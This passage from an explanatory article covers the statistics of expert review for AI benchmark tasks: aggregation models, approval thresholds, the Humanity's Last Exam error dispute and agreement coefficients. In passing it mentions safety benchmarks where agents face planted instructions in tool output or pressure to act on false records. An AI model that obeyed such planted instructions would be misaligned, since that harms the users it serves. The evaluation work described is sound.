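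In the full Dawid–Skene model, expert *j* approves sound tasks with probability *a*ⱼ and flawed ones with probability *b*ⱼ. As before, the odds that a task is sound start at *s*/(1 − *s*). An approval from expert *j* multiplies these odds by *a*ⱼ/*b*ⱼ, and a refusal multiplies them by (1 − *a*ⱼ)/(1 − *b*ⱼ).

The developer knows neither which tasks are sound nor each expert's approval rates, and needs one to work out the other. If the developer knew which tasks were sound, they could find each expert's approval rates by counting. With those rates, they could use the odds formula to calculate the chance that each task is sound. The usual solution is the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the rates and estimating these chances.

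1. Make a first guess at the chance that each task is sound. The share of experts who approved it will do, which gives the vaccine fridge task 0.8.
2. Estimate each expert's approval rates, counting every task as partly sound and partly flawed. Suppose an expert approved two tasks with chances of 0.9 and 0.8 and rejected one with a chance of 0.3. Together these count as 2.0 sound tasks, of which the expert approved 1.7, so *a*ⱼ is 0.85. They also count as 1.0 flawed tasks, of which the expert approved 0.3, so *b*ⱼ is 0.3. The estimate of *s* is 2.0 out of 3, or 0.67. (A real estimate needs far more than three tasks.)
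3. Put the new rates into the odds formula to update the chance that each task is sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers almost stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". The model would fit the verdicts just as well if the labels "sound" and "flawed" were swapped throughout, so the developer has to add the condition that experts approve sound tasks more often than flawed ones. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version for yes/no verdicts that starts from random accuracies between 0.5 and 1 instead of from guesses about the items. That version leaves out *s*, which amounts to assuming that half the items are positive. A developer who expects 70% of the tasks to be sound should put *s* back in.

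To see what the separate rates add, suppose that 70% of the pool is sound and that four of the five pharmacists approve 90% of sound tasks and 40% of flawed ones, as before. These four approve a task and the fifth refuses it. If the fifth is strict and approves only 60% of sound tasks and 20% of flawed ones, the refusal halves the odds that the task is sound, which leaves a 97% chance. If the fifth is lenient and approves 98% of sound tasks and 80% of flawed ones, the refusal divides the odds by ten, which leaves an 86% chance. Both tasks have 4 of 5 approvals, but the second is more than four times as likely to be flawed.

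The model can also show where another opinion would be most useful. Pullin and colleagues applied it to Dawid and Skene's original data, in which anaesthetists had rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The model left almost no doubt about the category for 40 of the patients. For one of the other five, it gave a 61% probability to one category and 39% to the next. A developer could send tasks with similarly split probabilities to a sixth expert.

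Two reviewers are also too few for this model unless there is outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two AI classifiers as raters to sort comments in computer code, and started the estimation from 400 comments that people had labelled. This is a sensible remedy, but two sets of verdicts can't determine the error rates by themselves, so the results depend heavily on those 400 labels and on the researchers' prior assumption that the classifiers were fairly accurate.

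### When the verdicts are not independent

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the Dawid–Skene model "a simplified version of reality" and explains that its key assumption is that verdicts are independent given the truth. If the fridge task is flawed, this assumption implies that learning the first pharmacist missed the flaw should not change the estimated chance that the second missed it too. But an ambiguity in one line of a leaflet is easy to miss, and the first pharmacist's failure is some evidence of that, so it should raise the estimate.

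Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, fitted the Dawid–Skene model to the verdicts of five dentists who had judged whether each of nearly 4,000 dental X-rays showed decay. The researchers then used the model to simulate new verdicts and compared the simulated vote counts with the real ones. The simulations had too many X-rays with middling counts. The dentists agreed more often than they would have if every decayed tooth were equally hard to recognise.

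The remedy was to give each X-ray a difficulty. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a dentist judges an X-ray correctly equal the dentist's ability minus the X-ray's difficulty. Each dentist has separate abilities for judging decayed and healthy teeth. Simulated counts then came close to the real ones.

Unanimous approval can be less reliable than it looks when some flaws are harder to spot than others. In the two-type model, experts approve 40% of flawed tasks. That average stays the same if half the flaws are obvious, such as a missing file, and experts approve 10% of those tasks, while the other half are subtle, like the ambiguous leaflet, and experts approve 70%. But about 6% of the tasks with 5 of 5 approvals are then flawed, compared with less than 1% in the simpler model. With 4 of 5 approvals, the chance that a task is sound falls from 91% to 81%. Nearly all the flawed tasks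 in both groups have subtle flaws.

Two experts can also give linked verdicts because they think alike. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to catch and miss the same cases of a disease. They fitted a model that assumed independence to 504,000 sets of simulated results. In a task review, a flawed task corresponds to a case of disease, and an objection corresponds to a positive test.

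The fitted model treated agreement between the two linked tests as evidence of accuracy. It therefore overestimated the share of cases they caught, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points, and underestimated how common the disease was. It also underestimated how often the two unlinked tests correctly cleared healthy people. In a task review, the equivalent mistakes would be to trust two like-minded experts too much, underestimate the flaws in the pool, and treat valid objections from the other experts as false alarms.

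It is hard to detect this after the fact. Okkaoglu and colleagues tried a common diagnostic plot that looks for pairs of tests whose agreement the model can't explain. It identified the linked pair 12.1% of the time and wrongly pointed to the two unlinked tests 64.9% of the time. These simulations had 500 to 5,000 patients each, which is more than the number of tasks in most expert reviews.

A simple check is to compare the number of unanimous tasks with the number the independence model predicts. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* reports results from five yes/no tests for campylobacter, a gut bacterium, on samples from 623 patients. All five tests were positive for 41 patients. The independence model predicted 34.2, and two models that allowed for links between tests predicted 42.4 and 40.2. The excess of about seven patients over the independence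 model could be chance, but linked verdicts would also produce a surplus of unanimous results.

A developer can reasonably use Dawid–Skene probabilities to decide which tasks to recheck first. But before using them to claim that 99% of the kept tasks are sound, the developer would need separate evidence, such as results from other experts who solved a sample of the unanimous tasks from scratch.

### How little five verdicts reveal about one task

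An approval count can also be used to estimate what share of all qualified experts would approve the task. Five verdicts are a small sample, so the margin of error is wide. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard way to calculate it. For 5 of 5 approvals, the lower end of the 95% interval is the approval probability *p* at which all five experts would approve only 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*⁵ = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.48, so a unanimous panel is compatible with slightly more than half of all qualified experts rejecting the task.

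The interval runs from about 28% to 99% for 4 of 5 approvals, and from about 15% to 95% for 3 of 5. These ranges overlap so much that a difference of one or two approvals is poor evidence that one task is more widely acceptable than another. The lower limit would rise to 69% with ten approvals out of ten, and to 83% with twenty out of twenty.

This is compatible with the two-type model, which gave a unanimous task a 99% chance of being sound. The interval uses only the five verdicts on that one task, while the model also uses what is known about the pool. If most tasks are sound and flawed ones rarely get five approvals, a task that does get five is probably sound. A developer who doesn't know *a*, *b* and *s* for the pool can't justify the 99% figure.

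The two figures also differ because the number of experts who would approve a task doesn't determine whether it is sound. Many experts might reject a sound task, for instance because they misread a criterion, or nearly all might approve a flawed one.

### Counting verdicts, tasks or criteria

An approval percentage can change considerably depending on what the developer counts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to expand human-written examples into scenarios that test whether AI agents behave safely under pressure. In one scenario, a building-permit assistant has a summary that wrongly lists every inspection as passed, and a user urges it to close the permit. Two students with a background in AI independently reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios. They rated the risk label, the realism and the tool design from 1 to 5, and a verdict counted as a pass if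 all three ratings were at least 3.

Of the 320 verdicts, 307 were passes, or 95.9%. This pass rate doesn't establish how many of the 160 scenarios passed with both students. That number could be as low as 147, if the 13 failing verdicts fell on 13 different scenarios, or as high as 153, if six scenarios failed twice and one failed once.

Jia and colleagues also report that the two students reached the same decision on 147 of the 160 scenarios and disagreed on 13. Those 13 disagreements account for all the failing verdicts, so the students never rejected the same scenario, and both passed the other 147 (91.9%). A developer who required both approvals would keep those 147 scenarios, while one who required a single approval would keep all 160.

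The students shared no rejections. Two people who each rejected about 4% of the scenarios at random would share an average of only 0.25 rejections, so this result looks much like chance. Some of the objections may still have been right, but the verdicts provide no evidence that the students were detecting the same flaws.

*BenchBench* (2026), in which models design test questions, allows a similar reconstruction. Two people checked 146 of the generated questions for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the questions, and at least one of them flagged five. So 141 questions received no flags, four received one, and one received two. The question that both people flagged is the best candidate for removal, but readers can't tell from either figure alone that it exists.

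Some projects count approvals of individual criteria within a task. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts a set of medical conversations and their grading criteria for use in Japan, with a model drafting many of the changes. Two physicians both approved 93.6% of the criteria, but the share of conversations with every criterion approved could be much lower. With about 13 criteria per conversation, it would be only about 42% if the remaining 6.4% were scattered at random. The share would be higher if the flagged criteria were concentrated in fewer conversations, which may well be the case. Many of the flags concerned duplicates or wording rather than medical errors.

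The choice of unit also affects the margin of error. In the review by Shahidi and colleagues, the engineers also checked 58 verdicts that the automatic grader had given on agents' work, usually two per task, and rated 40 of them (69%) correct. Because a badly described task can spoil both of its verdicts, Shahidi and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole tasks, which gave a 95% interval of 53% to 83%. Treating the 58 verdicts as independent would give a narrower interval of about 56% to 79%. For the same reason, 500 expert verdicts on 100 tasks contain less information about the generator than one verdict on each of 500 tasks.

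### What to publish

The most useful data a developer can publish is the number of tasks at each approval count, counted before any revision and separately for each criterion.

Revision can raise an approval figure substantially. For *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 128 scenarios against eight criteria, and a scenario needed approval from at least two. They approved 89 scenarios (about 70%) in the first round and 127 (99.2%) after two more rounds of revision. Only the first-round figure fairly reflects the quality of the original drafts. The paper doesn't break down the results by number of approvals, so readers can't tell how many scenarios all three reviewers approved and how many only two did.

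*LiveClin* (2026), a clinical benchmark, reports more of the process. One physician labelled each question and another inspected it. If they disagreed, the question went back to the first physician until they reached consensus. They settled 1,286 cases in the first loop, 109 in the second and 12 in the third. Because every case had to end in agreement, the informative figure is the 91.4% of cases settled in the first loop.

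Readers learn little from a histogram of ratings if the developer has already removed the low-rated tasks. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark about laboratory protocols, experts rated tasks on five qualities. The developers kept only tasks rated "Very Strong" or "Excellent" on four of them, then charted the ratings of those tasks. The chart therefore could not have contained a low rating on those four qualities, whatever the original pool was like. A kept task could have scored lower only on the fifth quality, the depth of reasoning in the rubric.

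Results for each criterion show what needs repair, but they can't replace the overall count. If a panel approves 95% of tasks on each of five criteria, the share of tasks that fail at least one could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Results by origin can also reveal differences that an overall rate hides. In *JHealthBench-L*, reviewers flagged 6.4% of criteria overall, but 14.1% of those that the project had kept as raw translations and only 5.0% of those that a model had redrafted.

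Ideally the developer also releases the individual verdicts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that evaluation projects commonly collect three to five ratings per item and merge them before anyone outside sees the data. They argue for releasing the unmerged ratings, with an identifier for each rater that stays the same across items.

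Their experiments give a practical reason. They simulated comparisons between two AI models using 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, an analysis that ignored who gave each rating produced a p-value of 0.019 for a difference in accuracy. Accounting for the same people rating many items raised the p-value to 0.045, so the evidence was weaker than it had looked.

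A task review needs only a spreadsheet with one row per verdict, listing the task, its version, the criterion, the verdict and a code in place of the reviewer's name. With that spreadsheet, anyone can rebuild the histogram, check whether one strict expert caused most of the 4-of-5 counts, and fit a Dawid–Skene model with different assumptions.

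## Choosing an approval threshold

A low threshold leaves flawed tasks in the benchmark, and a high one rejects sound tasks that an expert misread or judged too strictly. No threshold avoids both mistakes. Some developers also combine the threshold with rounds of revision, which changes what an approval means.

### Rules in use

One common rule is that every reviewer must approve. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 580 machine-generated scenarios for agents that handle email, calendars, customer service and similar work. The agent must call the right tools in the right order, sometimes while a tool returns errors or planted instructions. At least two people independently examined each scenario, along with records of three AI agents attempting it, and the benchmark kept only the scenarios that every reviewer approved. SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of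 coding tasks taken from real repositories, likewise removed a task if even one reviewer raised a serious objection.

Over three cycles, Naik and colleagues used the objections to rewrite the generator's instructions instead of patching individual scenarios. Rewriting the instructions can improve a benchmark more than a stricter approval rule would. In the two-type model from the previous section, an expert approves 90% of sound tasks and 40% of flawed ones. If 70% of the drafts are sound, about 8% of the tasks that two reviewers both approve are flawed. If better instructions raise the sound share to 85%, the flawed share falls to about 3% with the same reviewers and rule.

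A more lenient rule brings in a third reviewer to settle disagreements. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, used it for machine-generated scenarios that test whether models working with both text and images will produce unsafe content. Two experts reviewed each scenario template, and a third voted only if they disagreed, so a template effectively needed two approvals out of three. In the two-type model, the first two reviewers disagree on 27% of tasks. The developer therefore pays for an average of 2.27 reviews per task and reaches the same decisions as if all three had voted every time. (A tiebreaker who knows that a task is in dispute may of course read it differently.)

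Reviewers can also vote one after another, with approval needed at every stage. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, did this for human-written questions about what an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. In each of three rounds, a reviewer could pass a task, drop it or return it to its author, and a returned task started again from the first round. Of 3,466 tasks, 1,164 passed the first round, 559 the second and 522 the third.

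Reviewing in rounds saves work because nobody reviews a task that an earlier reviewer has dropped. Three verdicts on every task would have taken 10,398 reviews, while the three rounds took about 5,200, plus any added by returned tasks. But most tasks never get an approval count. If the first reviewer drops a task, nobody learns whether two others would have approved it.

The third round removed only 37 of the 559 tasks that reached it. Perhaps few flaws were left by then, or third-round reviewers tended to return faulty tasks for repair instead of dropping them. Reviewers may also have been more trusting because two colleagues had already passed the task. The totals are compatible with all three explanations.

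*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the strictest rule. Twenty experts wrote 138 tasks for agents, such as building a playable board game and then adding features to it, and four other experts reviewed them. If the reviewers did not all agree on a task, it was revised and reviewed again until all four approved it.

### Agreement reached after revision

Every finished AgencyBench task has 4 of 4 approvals because the review could not end without them. The count therefore does not measure how often four experts agree independently.

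Revision often improves a task. If the developer of the fridge task adds the missing sentence to the leaflet, corrects the answer to 37 and then gets five approvals, the new version is better. But the developer could instead tell the fifth pharmacist that everyone in hospitals adds the hours together, and the pharmacist, outnumbered four to one, might give in. The published count would be 5 of 5 in both cases, and readers could tell them apart only from the record of the first vote and the edits.

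Repeated voting also gives a flawed task more chances to be approved. In the two-type model, four independent experts all approve a flawed task 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). Suppose that nobody fixes the flaw, that experts who have approved the task keep their approval, and that the others vote afresh in each round. After three rounds, each expert has approved with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784, and the chance that all four have approved is about 38%. Real experts remember their objections, so 38% is probably too high, but the chance of approval still tends to rise with each round if experts can drop objections but can't withdraw approvals.

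A developer who wants independent agreement on the final version can show it to new experts who know nothing about the earlier objections. This costs extra, but having them review a sample of the revised tasks may be enough to find out whether the revisions worked.

### What each rule keeps and loses

The table compares these rules under the two-type model for 100 tasks, 70 of which are sound, assuming that nobody revises anything.

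| Approvals needed | Sound tasks kept | Flawed tasks kept | Flawed share of kept tasks | Share of sound tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 56.7 | 4.8 | 8% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 68.0 | 10.6 | 13% | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.0 | 1.9 | 4% | 27% |
| 4 of 4 | 45.9 | 0.8 | 2% | 34% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 12% | 1% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 64.3 | 2.6 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.3 | 0.3 | under 1% | 41% |

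With five experts, a threshold of 3 keeps almost every sound task, but about one in eight of the tasks it keeps is flawed. Raising the threshold to 4 removes about seven more flawed tasks along with five sound ones, a trade most developers would accept. Raising it to 5 removes another 23 sound tasks but only 2.3 more flawed ones.

A 3-of-3 rule and a 4-of-5 rule leave about the same share of flawed tasks, roughly 4%, but the 3-of-3 rule discards 27% of the sound tasks, compared with only 8% for the 4-of-5 rule. With two more experts, the developer can accept a task despite one mistaken objection without becoming much more likely to miss a real flaw.

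Requiring unanimous approval also becomes stricter as the panel grows. Two experts who each independently approve 90% of sound tasks will both approve 81% of them, while ten such experts will all approve only 35%. Unanimous approval can therefore be a fairly easy standard to meet or a very hard one, depending on the size of the panel.

These error rates depend on the pool of drafts as well as the threshold. If only 30% of the drafts are sound, about 18% of the tasks accepted at a threshold of 4 are flawed, instead of 4%. Subtle flaws also raise the rate: in the earlier example where half the flaws were subtle, 11% of the tasks accepted at a threshold of 4 are flawed, and about 6% are flawed even with full agreement. In that case, a developer might gain more by having one expert solve each task than by raising the threshold.

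### Which mistake costs more

The best threshold depends on how bad it is to keep a flawed task compared with losing a sound one. In the example, tasks with exactly 4 of 5 approvals include about ten sound tasks for every flawed one. They are worth keeping unless one flawed task does more harm than losing ten sound ones, in which case it is best to require all 5 approvals. Tasks with exactly 3 approvals include only about three sound tasks for every four flawed ones, so keeping them makes sense only if losing a sound task is worse than keeping a flawed one.

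Flawed tasks do the most harm when scores are high or close together. Suppose 4 tasks in 100 have graders that reject every correct answer, so that a perfect test-taker would score 96%. These tasks hardly matter if the best model scores 40%, but if it scores 93%, they account for 4 of every 7 failures. A developer who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should worry about such tasks even at low scores, because a grader that rejects successful attempts makes the model look safer than it is.

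Losing sound tasks matters more when the pool is small or each task is expensive. Generating a replacement is affordable at AutoSciBench's prices of $22 to $114 per task, and the experts' time may well cost more than the generator. A developer may prefer to repair doubtful tasks when people have to write the replacements or when only a few suitable cases exist.

The sound tasks that are discarded are also unlikely to be a random sample. Naik and colleagues excluded scenarios that an agent could complete equally well in several ways, because their grader compares the agent's tool calls with one reference sequence. This was a sensible way to avoid unfair grading, but such scenarios are common in office work, and the benchmark now contains fewer of them. Experts may also be quicker to reject unfamiliar or very difficult tasks, so a strict threshold would remove the tasks that a developer most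 wants to keep.

After the first vote, a developer can put off deciding whether to keep or discard some tasks. In the example, the tasks with 3 or 4 approvals include 28 sound ones and 9 flawed ones, so they are probably worth repairing or giving to someone to solve. Tasks with 5 approvals can go straight into the benchmark, and those with 2 or fewer are nearly all flawed.

### Requiring several criteria at once

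An expert usually approves a task only if it passes several criteria, and each added criterion is another chance to reject a sound task by mistake. Suppose this happens 3% of the time per criterion, independently. The expert then approves 89% of sound tasks with four criteria (0.97⁴) and 78% with eight (0.97⁸). If at least four of five experts must approve, the share of sound tasks that pass falls from 90% with four criteria to 70% with eight.

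Losing another fifth of the sound tasks may be worthwhile if the four extra criteria catch serious flaws that the others miss. If the extra criteria mostly concern style, the developer would do better to record the experts' opinions on them without using those opinions to decide which tasks to keep.

Lee and colleagues' rule of two approvals out of three was stricter than it sounds. To approve a template, a reviewer had to confirm that the harmful content it described belonged in its stated risk category and that every scenario built from it could plausibly lead a model to produce that content. A template for image output had four scenarios: creating a picture from text, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and editing a picture over several turns. One failed scenario was enough to reject the whole template, so an image template could fail in five ways, counting the risk category.

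A developer also has to decide whether the threshold applies to the whole task or to each criterion. Suppose one pharmacist calls the fridge task unrealistic, another calls it unclear, and the other three approve it. The task as a whole has 3 approvals out of 5, so it fails a threshold of 4. But 4 of 5 consider it realistic, 4 of 5 consider it clear, and nobody objects to the answer or the grader, so it would pass if the threshold applied to each criterion.

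Counting whole-task approvals is always at least as strict as counting approvals by criterion, because anyone who approves the task has accepted it on every criterion. Under counting by criterion, a task fails only if two experts find the same kind of fault. This is reasonable if most lone objections turn out to be mistakes, but risky if different experts know different things, as when only one panel member has the experience to judge whether the grader is fair.

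### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

An argument about errors in Humanity's Last Exam depended partly on how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 difficult, human-written questions across many academic fields. Each question received one to three reviews in a first round, and a second round selected the best questions. The instructions called for precise questions with one objectively correct answer, but first-round reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

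Questions also qualified only if frontier models failed them, which made flawed questions more likely to get through, because a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose stored answer is wrong. Suppose 10% of submitted questions have wrong stored answers, and models match the stored answer on 80% of the sound questions but only 5% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 submissions, 18 sound questions and 9.5 flawed ones would remain. The flawed share would rise from 10% to about 35% before any reviewer saw the questions. AutoSciBench has the same risk because it also keeps only tasks that a model fails.

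FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found the errors after testing its agents on the questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the company audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of these agents and some independent experts. FutureHouse reported that 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to Ríos, about half the answers had support in the literature and about a fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

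One disputed question asked how long a pharmacist may keep using a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The stored answer was one hour, based on an American pharmacy standard. FutureHouse read the standard as allowing one hour for single-dose vials but requiring ampules to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. The auditors also found lecture slides that could easily mislead a reader. A reviewer with five minutes might well have found those slides and approved the question.

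In further reviews of their own, Phan and colleagues found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% on the public questions and about 18% on a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. They said the 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. In their view, such rates are in line with other expert-level benchmarks, and doctors often disagree about complex health questions. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark they can keep updating.

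The makers have a good point about the rule, because counting the same verdicts differently raised the figure from 18% to 25%. The remaining gap between 25% and 29% is small and could come from chance, the different sets of questions, or FutureHouse's searches of the literature. FutureHouse's figure isn't a pure error rate either, since a published paper can be wrong and the company's own agent did part of the work.

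The argument that experts often disagree is weaker. Disagreement may explain the disputed questions, but it doesn't make them suitable for a test that accepts only one answer. The reviewers' instructions required an objectively correct answer, so a question that still divides qualified experts fails the benchmark's criterion, even if the stored answer is right. By the makers' lower figure, about one public question in seven could fail this way.

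Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) later checked the whole benchmark under a much stricter rule in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared the results with the stored answer. Internal experts then accepted a question unchanged only if they found no problem with its wording or answer and no serious ambiguity. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed.

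Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 stayed in a group labelled uncertain, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one.

Among the 73% of benchmark questions that did not pass unchanged, about half the stored answers were valid, and many of the faults were in the explanations, which do not affect a model's score. In biology and medicine, the team judged 38% of the answers in this group to be wrong. The share of wrong answers among all biology and medicine questions must be lower, because this group leaves out the questions that passed unchanged.

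Some corrections are debatable. One item covered speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if both models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics processors can produce tiny rounding differences between the two runs. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run such a system could reasonably defend the original.

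The corrections raised models' scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Part of this gain may be circular. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so they were more likely to catch errors that models had avoided than errors that models shared with the question writers. The seven models with published scores kept the same order on the corrected benchmark, except that two tied models separated slightly. The flaws had therefore affected estimates of how many expert questions a model could answer much more than comparisons between models.

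### Why survival rates are not comparable

Developers often report what share of their candidate tasks survived review. A low share can come from strict reviewers or from poor drafts, so it doesn't prove high standards. SkillGenBench, another agent benchmark, kept 27.6% of its candidates, SaaS-Bench kept 45% and Humanity's Sixth Sense kept 15.1%, but these figures can't be used to rank the three benchmarks by quality.

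The two-type model shows how misleading it can be to compare developers by the share of tasks they keep. Suppose one developer has a pool in which 70% of tasks are sound and requires all five experts to approve. Another has a pool in which 40% are sound and requires four approvals. Both keep about 42% of their tasks, but less than 1% of the first developer's kept tasks are flawed, compared with about 12% of the second's.

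Projects also differ in the quality of the tasks that reach their experts. A pipeline that runs many automatic checks will send its experts fewer bad tasks, so more will survive review even if the generator is no better. Repairs during review also raise the survival rate, as they did for SaaS-Bench. In AgencyBench, the developers revised disputed tasks until they passed, so survival depends largely on how long the developers were willing to keep revising.

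Reviewers may also reject sound tasks because they don't belong in the benchmark. About two thirds of the tasks for Humanity's Sixth Sense failed in the first round, many because people could answer them just by looking carefully at the picture. Such tasks could be sound in a benchmark of visual perception. The number of rejected tasks can't establish the quality of the remaining ones, although Guo and colleagues call this attrition "the primary driver of dataset quality". Their test with people is better evidence. Twenty annotators answered the finished questions in their own words, under the same conditions as the models, and 93.1% of their answers met every grading criterion. That result would be very unlikely if many of the questions were unclear or had wrong answers.

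## Agreement coefficients and why they can contradict the approval rate

An approval rate measures how often experts approved tasks, but not whether they objected to the same ones. Many benchmark papers therefore also report an agreement coefficient, which compares the agreement between reviewers with the agreement expected by chance. The two numbers can seem to conflict because a panel can approve 95% of tasks and still have a coefficient below zero.

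### How the coefficients work

Suppose two experts judge 100 tasks. Both approve 90, and each rejects 5 that the other approves, so they never reject the same task. Their raw agreement, the share of tasks on which they give the same verdict, is 90%.

Some of that could be luck. As AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* explains, two reviewers who are unsure about a case and choose arbitrarily will often make the same choice, because they have so few options. Most coefficients therefore estimate the agreement expected by chance, *E*, and compare it with the raw agreement, *A*:

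coefficient = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate *E*. In the table, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two experts' approval rates and *p* is their average. All three are 0.95 in this example.

| Coefficient | Agreement expected by chance (*E*) | *E* in the example | Coefficient in the example |
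|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Fleiss's kappa | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss, with a small correction for sample size | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) | 0.095 | 0.89 |

Researchers usually write alpha as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For *n* tasks with two verdicts each, *D*ₑ is 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 2*n*/(2*n* − 1). Alpha also works with missing verdicts and with graded ratings, where a large gap between two ratings counts as more disagreement than a small one.

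Fleiss's kappa works for larger panels too, where *A* is the average share of expert pairs that agree. If four of five experts approve a task, 6 of the 10 pairs agree. The three pools in the section on approval counts all have an 80% approval rate, but Fleiss's kappa is about 0 when each vote independently has an 80% chance of being an approval, 1 when every task has five approvals or none, and −0.25 when every task has four approvals.

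### Why kappa falls when nearly everything is approved

Two experts who each rejected 5 of 100 tasks at random would agree on 90.5 tasks on average, because both approve almost everything. The pair in the example agreed on 90, so kappa is slightly below zero.

With so few rejections, kappa depends almost entirely on whether the experts reject the same tasks. If three of each expert's five rejections were for the same tasks, raw agreement would rise only to 96%, but kappa would rise to 0.58. If the pool were more evenly divided, with both experts approving 45 tasks and both rejecting another 45, the original 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

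The two students who reviewed the ForesightSafety-SAGE scenarios never rejected the same one. Their kappa was about −0.04 and their AC1 was 0.91.

### A defect or a fair warning?

Critics call this the kappa paradox and consider it a defect. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once more than about 60% of cases belong to one category, even if the reviewers are as accurate as before. Suppose two experts, judging independently, each approve 95% of sound tasks and 10% of flawed ones. If half the pool is sound, they agree on 86% of tasks and kappa is 0.72. If 95% of the pool is sound, they agree on 90%, but kappa drops to 0.41 because there are fewer flawed tasks to agree about, although their accuracy on each kind of task is unchanged.

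The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative to Cohen's kappa in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). He argues that reviewers agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess between two verdicts matches the other reviewer's verdict half the time. Chance agreement should therefore never exceed 0.5, whereas Cohen's formula put it at 0.905 in the example. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 but an AC1 of 0.757.

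AC1 estimates how often experts guess from how evenly their verdicts are split, so it treats a high approval rate as a sign that they rarely guess. That assumption is doubtful in task review. Experts may approve nearly everything because the tasks are clearly sound, or because they skim each task and approve by default. Two experts who each approved a random 95% of the tasks without opening them would have a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90.

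For task review, the low kappa is a valid warning that these verdicts don't show the experts can tell sound tasks from flawed ones. The experts may be unable to, or the pool may have contained almost no flawed tasks, so the low kappa doesn't prove that the panel is bad. AC1 is higher, but when most verdicts are approvals, it stays close to raw agreement and adds little to it.

*GRADUS* (2026), a paper on the lessons that AI agents can learn from their environments, shows that AC1 can be high even when annotators never agree on an objection. Annotators checked whether the graders of its tasks were too strict. In the airline tasks, they agreed 78.1% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.728, which the paper describes as strong agreement. These figures imply an *E* of 0.195, so about 11% of the verdicts were objections. The annotators disagreed on about 22% of tasks, and because each disagreement contains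 one objection and one approval, the disagreements account for all the objections. No two annotators can therefore have objected to the same grader, and Fleiss's kappa would be about −0.12. The retail figures, 84.6% and 0.821, lead to the same conclusion.

Verbal labels add to the confusion. *GRADUS* calls an AC1 of 0.789 for task correctness "substantial", a term that Landis and Koch used for kappas between 0.61 and 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says the labels shouldn't be applied to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. It is more useful to publish the four counts behind the coefficient: both approve, only the first approves, only the second approves, and both reject.

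### High ratings with almost no agreement

*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot review of L2-Bench, a benchmark about teaching English. One task asks for a 45-minute lesson plan for teenagers, based on a text about AI in music. AI models drafted the tasks, scoring criteria and reference answers, and experts revised them. In the pilot, 39 master's students rated 325 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5.

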